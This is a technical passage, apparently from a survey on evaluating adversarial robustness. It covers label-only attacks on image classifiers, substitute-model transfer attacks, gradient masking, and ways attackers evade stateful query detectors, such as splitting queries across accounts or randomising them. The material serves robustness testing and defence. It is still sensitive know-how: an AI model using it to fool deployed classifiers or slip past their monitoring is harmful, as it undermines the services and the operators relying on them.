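The factor 0.64 is 2/π, and it arises because the attacker sees only signs. With 100 directions and d = 784, the cosine is 0.27, compared with 0.34 when the attacker sees the slope along each direction. But central differences take two queries per direction, so 100 score queries cover only 50 directions and give a cosine of 0.245. Once the attacker has reached the boundary, a label is nearly as useful as a score.

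The attacker has to start very close to the boundary. If the starting point is at a distance Δ from the boundary and the neighbours spread by β in that direction, the useful part of the estimate is multiplied by exp(−Δ²/2β²). This factor is 0.61 when Δ = β and 0.01 when Δ = 3β, where nearly all the neighbours have the same label.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on ordinary networks. The table shows the median size of the change to the input when any wrong label counts as a success.

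| Dataset and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, l2 | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | Boundary Attack | 0.788 | 0.700 | 0.243 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | HopSkipJump | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
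| ImageNet, l2 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, l2 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

With enough queries, the two attacks give nearly the same results on MNIST in the l2 norm, which suggests that both are close to the best they can do there. Boundary Attack was designed for the l2 norm and does much worse in l-infinity.

HopSkipJump also works well against the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD. With 50,000 queries per image and an l-infinity budget of 0.3, it reduced accuracy to 87.58%, slightly below the 88% or so that Square Attack and the best white-box attack of the time reached. This difference means little, because the random error is about one percentage point with 1,000 images, the sample size in the other MNIST tests of HopSkipJump. An evaluator with only labels can evidently reduce this network's accuracy about as much as one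 with the weights. HopSkipJump never uses the model's own gradients, so flat scores do not stop it. It succeeded on 99% of images at the same budget against a network trained by defensive distillation, which leaves many white-box attacks without a usable gradient.

### Searching over directions

Ray search turns the label-only problem into an ordinary minimisation. For a direction θ, define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the classifier errs on x + λ·θ/‖θ‖

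The attacker looks for the θ with the smallest g. The attacker can measure each value of g with one bisection, so methods built for scores apply to it. If the ray along θ never reaches a misclassified input, g is infinite. For the two-feature classifier, g is 1 along (−1, 0), 0.75 along (0, 1) and 0.6 along (−0.6, 0.8), the direction of the l2 solution.

The OPT attack estimates the gradient of g from finite differences, so it needs a new bisection for every direction it tries. Its successor, Sign-OPT, needs only one query per direction. It tests whether a slightly different direction θ′ is better than θ by querying the point at distance g(θ) from the input along θ′. If the classifier errs there, the boundary along θ′ is no further away than along θ. Sign-OPT typically does this for 200 random directions and adds them up, each with the sign given by its query, much as HopSkipJump does with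 its neighbours.

For l-infinity budgets, RayS considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1. The best change against a two-class linear classifier without pixel limits has this form. RayS starts with +1 everywhere. It flips the signs of one large block of pixels at a time, keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer, and then moves on to smaller blocks. In the example, the boundary is 3 away along (1, 1), and flipping the first sign reduces the distance to 0.43, the exact minimum. ADBA, a later version, saves queries by comparing two flips directly instead of measuring the distance for each.

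### Label-only attacks from December 2025 to September 2026

Three recent methods improve different stages of ray search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARS-OPT, which changes how the attack moves from one direction to the next. It keeps a running sum of past steps (momentum) and estimates the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to take it. If g is smooth and convex, an idealised version approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT, but in practice g need not be convex. The mean l2 changes on 1,000 ImageNet images show when the method helps.

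| Attack | Inception-v4, any label, 4,000 queries | Inception-v4, any label, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, chosen label, 20,000 queries | Swin Transformer, any label, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 26.31 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.27 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 24.24 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, low-resolution directions | 10.38 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 |
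| ARS-OPT, gradients from two other networks | 4.41 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone does not beat Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 when any wrong label counts as success, but it helps when the attacker must produce a chosen label, and on the Swin Transformer. The larger gains come from drawing random directions at 56 × 56 pixels and enlarging them, or from using gradients from other networks. QEBA, a 2020 attack that also searches a smaller space, reaches 3.66 in the 10,000-query test on Inception-v4, slightly better than ARS-OPT with low-resolution directions.

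Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improve the starting direction. Their DPAttack generates noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image and keeps only the signs of the noise, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the decision boundary is 0.078 along such a direction, compared with 0.315 for uniform noise and 0.518 for the all-plus direction that RayS starts from. The attack then flips signs in groups that follow the noise pattern, rather than in equal blocks of the image. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 0.05, where any wrong label counts as a success.

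| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage of a good start is largest below 100 queries and disappears by 5,000. The HopSkipJump column is hard to believe. In the original tests, also on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the median l-infinity change was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of those attacks would have succeeded at a budget of 0.05. Different images could hardly explain a fall to 21%, and poor settings are a more likely cause. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is more informative. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% to 22.5% of images, depending on the version, and RayS on 20.5%. That difference is within the random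 error for 200 images.

When the attacker wants a chosen label, most directions from the original image never reach that class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a reference image that the classifier already assigns to the class, and uses the signs of its difference from the original as the direction. On ImageNet, such directions reach the class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from images of other classes. To get varied candidates, GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours the reference image, or adds noise to it. It tests each candidate with a single query and passes the first that succeeds to RayS.

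On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 queries and a budget of 0.03, GuidedRay produced the chosen label for 81.0% of images, against 69.5% for the best earlier attack tested and 38.9% for RayS. On ImageNet, with a much larger budget of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images with one reference image and 77.4% with thirty, while RayS never succeeded. The number of reference images can matter more than the choice of attack, so evaluators should report it.

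GuidedRay reached the chosen label for at most 5.7% of images against two CIFAR-10 networks with robust training. This does not imply a robust accuracy of about 94%, because robust accuracy counts every wrong label as an error, and an attack that must produce one particular label misses most of those errors.

### Where label-only attacks fail

Random answers harm bisection most. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 15 answers in a bisection are right only 46% of the time, and one early mistake permanently confines the search to the wrong half. Random answers affect the estimate of the boundary's direction much less. Its useful part shrinks to 90% of its size, so using 23% more neighbours restores the original quality.

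Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect of replacing labels at random on MNIST. HopSkipJump's median distance was nearly four times as large with 5% of labels replaced, and six times as large with 10%. Making each query three times and taking the majority label almost restored the original distance at 5%, but at 10% the distance was still about twice the original.

PopSkipJump replaces bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, and maintains a probability distribution over the curve's centre, steepness and noise level. It chooses each query that should be most informative about the curve. Once the search has located the centre, the noise estimate determines how many neighbours are needed to match the cosine that HopSkipJump gets without noise. PopSkipJump's median distance stayed the same with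 0%, 5% and 10% of labels replaced. It also reached roughly the same distances on networks that randomly drop units, add noise to the input or crop it, so these defences had slowed the attack without moving the boundary. At high noise levels, one attack can take a million queries.

Accuracy under attack does not isolate the robustness of a randomised classifier, because random answers lower its accuracy even on clean inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead measure the distance to the point where the correct label and another label become equally likely.

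A strongly curved boundary misleads the estimate even when every label is exact, because the neighbours no longer lie on two sides of a flat surface. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove a bound on the resulting bias. Let D be the current distance to the original image and R the smallest radius with which the boundary can bend nearby. With the attack's usual spacing of neighbours, the cosine between the average estimate and the true direction is at least about

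1 − 1.1·(D/R)²

If D is half of R, the guaranteed cosine is 0.72. If D equals R, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Closer neighbours reduce the bias but require a finer bisection. Even with exact directions, the convergence theorem guarantees only convergence to a point where the boundary is perpendicular to the line back to the original. A separate region of misclassified inputs may be closer to the original, so an evaluator should restart the attack from several inputs.

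Rounding the input can also defeat HopSkipJump. For an MNIST digit at a distance of 1.5, the neighbours that HopSkipJump queries differ from the boundary point by about 0.02 grey levels per pixel. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would round away nearly all of these differences. PopSkipJump's wider spacing makes the difference about four grey levels per pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump works about equally well over a wide range of spacings, so an evaluator can increase the spacing.

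Small query limits make a classifier look more robust than it is, and the size of the error depends on the dataset. As the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the median l2 distance between HopSkipJump's adversarial examples and the original images fell by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST and 12 on ImageNet, where it was still falling at 25,000 queries. The error can also differ between two classifiers, so an evaluator should plot distance against queries for each and check that both curves have levelled off before comparing their distances.

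### How many queries an attacker must make

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves lower bounds on the number of queries needed by any possible attack, not only known ones, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After q queries, it must commit to a rule for changing every possible input. Under the paper's main definition, the attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

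The proof counts the different rules an attacker could end up with, which number at most 2^q after q queries with yes-or-no answers. If each rule works against at most a fraction P of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about log₂(1/P) queries. The attacker therefore needs more queries when training can produce many very different boundaries.

They apply this to two artificial tasks:

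- A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training point. On data from two parallel line segments in the plane, an attack that comes close to the full-knowledge result needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training points.
- A quadratic network squares the outputs of its hidden layer, so its boundary is an ellipsoid. On data from two concentric spheres, the bound is proportional to the dimension d. Głuch and Urbanke prove it only for a simplified model of the network's errors and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They expect that about d² queries would be enough.

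An attack on a linear classifier on the same two segments would need only two bisections, however many training points the classifier had. The classifier type can therefore change the number of bisections an attack needs, even on identical data. A kernel machine with a very small width classifies much like a nearest-neighbour rule, but the theorem does not cover it.

These bounds apply to attacks on the whole distribution. An attacker targeting one image needs to know only the decision boundary near that image, which may take far fewer queries. Because a robustness test attacks each image separately, the bounds don't justify stopping the test early.

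### Detecting near-duplicate queries

An operator can also watch for attacks. HopSkipJump and similar methods send thousands of almost identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do. A stateful detector stores a compact fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match.

Similarity alone produces many false alarms, because consecutive frames from a security camera are also nearly identical. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also check how the classifier's probabilities change over time. Because an attack chooses each query in response to earlier answers, these probabilities follow a pattern that the researchers do not expect in harmless footage. The operator can see the probabilities even if customers receive only labels. In tests with Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA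 and Square Attack, the detector caught every attack sequence and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. Earlier detectors caught 97% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged 42% of harmless ones.

If one sequence in a thousand is an attack, even a 6% false-alarm rate gives the operator about 60 false alarms for each real one. An attacker may also spread queries over several accounts, which defeats detectors that examine each account separately. Fast fingerprints only approximate similarity, so detectors that use them can miss related queries, and Lee and colleagues respond by adding secret randomness to theirs. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a widely studied fingerprint detector, never detected a randomised version of DPAttack in runs of up to 100 queries. Attacks that succeed within 50 queries give any detector fewer queries to examine.

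Detection makes an attack harder to carry out but does not change the classifier's decision boundary. Someone measuring the classifier's robustness should therefore switch the detector off, and test the detector separately if they want to know how safe the whole service is.

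## Testing through a substitute model

Label-only attacks need new queries for every image. An attacker can instead use queries to train a copy of the target, called a substitute model, and then attack any number of images without further queries. The attacker has the substitute's weights, so they can run any white-box attack on it. The method relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another.

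### Training on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues attacked MetaMind's digit classifier as follows:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels.
3. Train a substitute network F on the labelled set.
4. For each input x in the set, add the new input x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_k(x)), where k is the target's label for x and F_k is the substitute's output for class k.
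5. Return to step 2. After a few rounds, attack the substitute with FGSM and submit the altered images to the target.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The substitute used to reach the 84.24% error rate on MetaMind was only 81.2% accurate. Another substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It was 67.0% accurate, and MetaMind still mislabelled 78.72% of the images made with it. Substitutes could not learn the task when the queries were random noise images.

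The step in the formula raises the substitute's output for class k, which moves the new input away from the substitute's decision boundary. Reversing the sign every three rounds sends some inputs towards the boundary instead. When both models were networks, this raised the share of matching labels from 78% to 89%.

Eight hundred label queries were enough to train a logistic regression substitute for Amazon's digit classifier. Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the images altered to fool the substitute, at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Amazon's model also used logistic regression, which made it unusually easy to copy.

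### When the gradients disagree

An FGSM step on the substitute follows the signs of the substitute's gradient ĝ. If the target's score is roughly linear with gradient g, the step lowers the target's margin by

ε · Σᵢ gᵢ·sign(ĝᵢ)

A step that used the signs of the target's own gradient g would lower it by ε·‖g‖₁. The attack therefore assumes that the substitute's gradient has the same signs as the target's on the features where the target's gradient is largest.

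Matching labels do not guarantee this. Suppose the first feature equals 2 in every ordinary input to the two-feature classifier, whose score is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1. A substitute with the score −3x₁ − 4x₂ + 13 agrees with it on every ordinary input, because both scores equal 7 − 4x₂. At (2, 1), FGSM on the substitute raises both features by ε, and the substitute errs once ε passes 0.43. The target's score falls from 3 to 3 − ε, so the attack needs a change of 3 to fool the target, seven times the target's minimal distortion. An evaluator who tested this way with a budget of 0.5 would wrongly count the input as safe. The extra inputs in step 4 reduce the problem because they lie where ordinary inputs do not.

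*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) traces the success of a transferred attack to three quantities: the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the substitute's gradient, and the variance of the substitute's loss. Simple substitutes often work better than complex ones, because an attack on a complex model's irregular loss surface can end at a peak that only the substitute has. The paper's attacks also change each input as much as the attack's limit allows instead of stopping at the substitute's boundary, since the target's boundary may lie a little further away.

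An evaluator should check how well the substitute learned before interpreting a failed attack. Across Papernot and colleagues' nine substitutes for an MNIST network, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that accuracy and transfer are strongly related, although Papernot and colleagues conclude that they are not, based on three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier.

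*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that a linear SVM substitute matched 80% of another SVM's labels but only 12% of a logistic regression model's, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Both models are linear, so the SVM could have represented a similar boundary, and the failure probably came from the training procedure. A target can be vulnerable even when substitutes copy it poorly. Neural network substitutes matched only 61% of a decision tree's labels, but the tree was the most vulnerable model in a separate test of transfer between model types, where it mislabelled 87% of the images made to fool logistic regression.

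Substitutes are most useful when the target's own gradients mislead an attack. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples of size 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. Direct FGSM fooled it on 10.1% of images, while FGSM on a substitute fooled it on 38.5%. When they trained with size 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.3%. This low rate could mean that the network was robust or that the substitute's gradients pointed in the wrong direction. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers had nevertheless used this attack to argue that their defences were robust.

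### A classifier that counts errors

Zero-one-loss classifiers are a good test of that argument. A linear one has the usual score w·x + b, but training minimises the number of misclassified training points directly:

(1/n) · (number of points with yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) < 0)

The hinge loss grows with a misclassified point's distance from the boundary, so one distant outlier can tilt the boundary of an SVM. The zero-one loss counts that outlier as just one error. However, a tiny change to w usually changes no labels, so the zero-one loss has zero gradient almost everywhere. Finding the best w is also NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. Rather than follow a gradient, Xie, Xue and Roshan's *Stochastic coordinate descent for 01 loss and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks* changes one weight at a time, chooses the best b, and keeps changes that reduce the number of errors.

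They attacked this model and a linear SVM through a substitute network with two hidden layers. Both classifiers started with about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The SVM's accuracy fell to 0% within ten rounds, while that of a majority vote of ten zero-one-loss runs stayed near 10%. Results were similar on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

Random guessing among ten classes also gives 10%, so the zero-one-loss model had lost most of its useful accuracy too. The models also differed in more than their loss, since the zero-one-loss model combined a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes, while the SVM used one classifier per class. The published algorithm sets no limit on the total perturbation and draws its step size at random between −0.1 and 0.1, so about half the steps would go the wrong way. The SVM's 0% accuracy is hard to reconcile with these random steps,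 so the researchers may have made the test images differently.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the classifier is hard for a substitute to approximate because the zero-one loss has many equally good solutions and a discrete search space. A poor fit would not imply that misclassified inputs are further away, and the paper reports neither the substitute's fit nor any distances. One result does point to the quality of the substitute, because the classifiers were the same as before but the attacker had less data. When the attacker added only 50 images per round on STL-10, accuracy stayed above 5% for the SVM and above 20% for the zero-one-loss vote.

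### Attacking the model with its own weights

In the first follow-up, *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) checked the substitute's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was close to the target's, so the substitute had learned the task. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the substitute copies the target's predictions, because two classifiers that are each 80% accurate can disagree on 40% of inputs. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to using accuracy to judge how well a kernel machine copies a network. They also count how often the two models make the same mistake on the same input.

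Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) ran a more direct test in a second follow-up, *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*. They trained four models to separate the first two CIFAR-10 classes. The zero-one-loss network has one hidden layer of 20 units that output only +1 or −1, and the ordinary network uses smooth sigmoid units. The table shows each model's accuracy on adversarial images made from each source at an l-infinity budget of 0.0625.

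| Source of the attack | Linear SVM | Linear zero-one-loss | Ordinary network | Zero-one-loss network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 81.1% | 88.7% | 84.2% |
| Linear SVM | 0% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 70.1% |
| Linear zero-one-loss | 76.0% | 0.8% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network | 0% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 63.7% |
| Zero-one-loss network | 81.7% | 80.0% | 88.5% | 66.9% |

When the attack uses the linear zero-one-loss model's own weights, that model's accuracy falls to 0.8%, close to the SVM's 0%. The attack is a gradient-sign step, which gives the worst-case perturbation for a two-class linear model, so the two models are about equally fragile at this budget. Testing with only the SVM as a substitute would have overstated the zero-one-loss model's robust accuracy by 40 percentage points.

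The zero-one-loss model was also a poor substitute. In a separate test, it gave the same label as its target on most clean images but on far fewer adversarial ones. Attacks built with it hardly affected any model, even another zero-one-loss model with the same random seed. Xue and colleagues conclude that the boundaries run in different directions, as in the two-feature example.

This may be because training starts from random weights and does not have to remove random parts that cause no errors. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so these random parts largely cancel out in the score, but they can still determine the sign of each weight. If each weight has a useful part of size 1 and a random part with a standard deviation of 10, its sign matches the useful part only 54% of the time. A sign step based on these weights then changes the score of a model that has only the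 useful part by 8% as much as a step with the correct signs would.

The evidence therefore supports non-unique solutions as a reason for failed transfer. It also supports the alternative explanation that the substitute fitted the target badly, if a good fit means matching the direction of the gradient as well as the labels. None of the experiments isolates the effect of the discrete search, and a trained linear model has a flat boundary regardless of how the search found it.

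Non-unique solutions can even make the linear zero-one-loss model less robust. On MNIST digits 0 and 1, at a budget of 0.3, the same direct attack left the SVM with 11.9% accuracy and the zero-one-loss model with 0%. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* explains that when the classes are easy to separate, the search stops at the first boundary without training errors, which may lie right beside one class. The SVM instead places its boundary as far from both classes as it can.

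One result favours the zero-one loss. After Xue and colleagues rounded every CIFAR-10 pixel value to 0 or 1, the direct attack at 0.0625 left the zero-one-loss model with 62.4% accuracy and the SVM with 0%. Failed transfer cannot explain this difference, because the attack on each model used that model's own weights. The loss can therefore affect real robustness, but whether it helps or hurts depends on the data.

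### The missing distances

The decision boundary of a linear model trained with zero-one loss is a hyperplane, so an evaluator can calculate each image's exact distance from it. None of the four papers compares these distances with the SVM's. The direct attacks show only how many images lie within one chosen perturbation budget of the boundary.

*Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* reports trying to measure the distances with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, but both programs crashed on the linear models. The paper attributes the difficulty to finding the minimal distortion being NP-hard, which is true for some neural networks but not for a single hyperplane. The problem is harder for a majority vote of many hyperplanes, because its boundary is made of many flat pieces. Voting may also average out the random parts of the weights, so a vote could be more robust than the individual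 hyperplanes.

The same paper argues that the model is hard to attack if its parameters stay hidden. But for a single two-class hyperplane, the pixel-by-pixel label-only search recovers the signs of the weights. On CIFAR-10 this takes about 3,100 queries, including the bisections, and the signs can then be used to attack every image.

### Zero-one-loss networks

The network in the table is harder to judge because its score has no useful gradient. Its hidden units change only when an input crosses one of their boundaries. Xue and colleagues attacked it by trying a step against each hidden unit in turn, which reduced its accuracy to 66.9%. Images transferred from the ordinary network reduced it further, to 63.7%, even though that attack didn't use the network's weights. The researchers acknowledge that their direct attack may be weak.

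Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, therefore used HopSkipJump, which queries the target directly and does not depend on transfer. They tested a vote of 100 networks on five CIFAR-10 images. The l-infinity changes ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 for the zero-one-loss networks and from 0.03 to 0.09 for ordinary ones, and were larger for the zero-one-loss networks on four of the five images. The average l2 change over four of the images was 2.23 for the zero-one-loss networks and 0.86 for ordinary ones. A substitute attack with a budget of 0.125 gave the same ranking, with accuracy of about 40% for the zero-one-loss networks and almost 0% for ordinary ones.

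These results are better evidence of robustness than failed transfer alone, but they come from only five images. The researchers limited HopSkipJump to 100 iterations, although a check on one image with 10, 100 and 500 iterations gave the same relative distances. The vote's boundary also consists of pieces of up to 2,000 hyperplanes, and the corners between them can distort HopSkipJump's estimate of direction. On one image, Boundary Attack gave an l2 distance of 10.58 and HopSkipJump gave 2.21, so a single attack can overestimate the distance by a factor of almost five. A stronger test would run Square Attack on the whole test set, using the number of votes for each class as the score.

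### Transfer between model families in 2025 and 2026

Attacks built on simple substitutes can fool very different targets. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacks large language models that classify network traffic. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, attacks built on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.1% for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The best substitute varied by dataset. On one dataset, logistic regression reached 56.6% and XGBoost 47.9%, while on another, a small neural network did best, with 39.6%.

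*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies large pretrained models for tabular data. On one dataset, attacks built on such a model reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 56.7%, lower than attacks built on other tree models did. Transfer depended much more on the dataset and the pair of models than on the attack's random seed, so repeating an attack with new seeds does not replace trying other substitutes.

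The substitute's training matters as well as its model family. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses small image classifiers to attack larger ones and reports that adversarially trained models make better substitutes than ordinarily trained ones.

This problem especially affects comparisons between model families. If the substitute is a neural network, its gradients may align better with those of other networks than with those of kernel machines, which would make the kernel machines look more robust than they are. Yadav and colleagues avoid this bias in their image tests by attacking each model directly with AutoAttack and SPSA.

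## Telling real robustness from hidden gradients

A gradient-based attack can fail because there are no misclassified inputs within the perturbation budget, or because there are some but the gradient does not lead to them. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a classifier look robust without moving its decision boundary. Zero-one-loss networks are an extreme example, but networks whose gradients look normal can have the same problem.

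### A margin with a ripple

Suppose an attacker can move an image a distance t along a line, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. The margin starts at 0.05 and changes by

f(t) = −t + 0.02·sin(200t)

Increasing t lowers the margin overall, and the classifier misclassifies the input once t passes 0.048. However, the derivative is −1 + 4·cos(200t), which is +3 at t = 0. The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.02, but its wavelength is so short that it dominates the slope.

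An attacker who follows the derivative moves in the negative direction. A gradient-sign step of 0.1 ends at t = −0.1, where the margin has risen to 0.13. PGD with small steps gets stuck in the nearest local minimum, at t = −0.007, where the margin is 0.037. Both attacks fail at a budget of 0.1, which is twice the minimal distortion.

With a central difference of step h, the estimated slope at t = 0 is −1 + 0.02·sin(200h)/h.

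| Step h | Estimated slope | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +2.97 | wrong |
| 0.01 | +0.82 | wrong |
| 0.02 | −1.76 | right |
| 0.05 | −1.22 | right |

The shortest step gives almost the exact derivative, so its estimate has the same wrong sign. Any step longer than 0.02 gives the right sign at every t, because the ripple then contributes less than 1 to the slope. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* similarly distinguishes a gradient, which describes an infinitely small region, from SPSA, which measures the effect of a finite change.

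With many features, the step has to be longer. Suppose t is the amount by which all 784 pixels of a digit move, each in its own fixed direction. A random plus-or-minus pattern mostly cancels out along that line, so an SPSA step of 0.05 typically changes t by only 0.05/√784, or about 0.002. The average estimate still points the wrong way, and the step would have to exceed 0.23 to correct it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) ran both NES and SPSA with a step of 0.001. Random restarts also typically shift t by only 0.002, so nearly every PGD run ends in the same dip.

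A label-only attack avoids the ripple. Bisection between t = 0 and t = 0.1 finds the boundary at 0.048 without measuring any slope.

The example also shows why a common test for masked gradients proves little. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, compares computed slopes with central differences along random directions of length 1 and treats close agreement as a sign that the gradients are not masked. Its longest step, 0.01, changes a typical pixel in a 224 by 224 colour image by less than a hundredth of a grey level. Agreement at this scale shows that the gradient code is correct, but the slopes in the example, 3 and 2.97, also agree.

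### Where masking comes from

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The papers proposing these defences claimed robustness against white-box attacks but gave no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

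Some of these defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually alters no digits, so the gradient is zero, although a larger change alters several. Athalye and colleagues attack such models with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model to get its output but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the replacement is a ramp. For a step that barely changes the image, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

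At a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, BPDA reduced the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network from 50% to 0%. It reduced the accuracy of a second version, which added adversarial training (training on attacked images), from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. There was already reason to doubt the original evaluation, because attack images transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

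Randomness masks gradients differently. If a model resizes and pads each image at random, each gradient applies to only one random draw, and a step along it may not help the attack on the next draw. Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws at every step. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although the designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over so many possibilities as computationally impossible.

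Gradients can also vanish or explode in a long computation, because they are products of many factors. PixelDefend creates such a computation by cleaning each image with many optimisation steps before classifying it. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Gradients can vanish even in a classifier with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 network computed scores of 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax converts these scores to probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero. When this network was trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the gradient at PGD's first step was zero for all 1,000 such bubbles tested, but it was never zero for a linear SVM.

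### Training against a single step

Adversarial training with FGSM creates gradient masking that does not come from the architecture. The network can lower its training loss by moving the decision boundary away from the images. It can also lower the loss without becoming robust, by changing the signs of the gradient at each image so that the FGSM step is harmless.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks. The loss rises sharply very close to the image and then quickly falls, so a full-sized step overshoots the peak. One network kept 73% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but 0% under PGD. Another, trained with a perturbation budget of 16/255, was more accurate on FGSM images made with that budget (88.5%) than on unmodified ones (71%).

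The change can happen suddenly, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD dropped from 0.82 to 0.00.

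A short iterative attack can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where it starts, less than the 8/255 budget.

Testing FGSM at several step sizes can reveal when gradients are hidden. According to *SORA* (2026), a collapsed network's accuracy drops sharply at some step sizes and stays unexpectedly high at others.

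Masking can appear even when none of these causes is present. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser, with PGD, for at most one pass through the data. Every part is differentiable, and a shortcut connection carries the image past the denoiser's layers, a design that normally helps gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combined model had these accuracies:

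| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% |
| PGD with finite differences | 5% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| PGD that ignores the denoiser when computing gradients | 0% |

An evaluator therefore cannot rule out masking by reading a description of the model.

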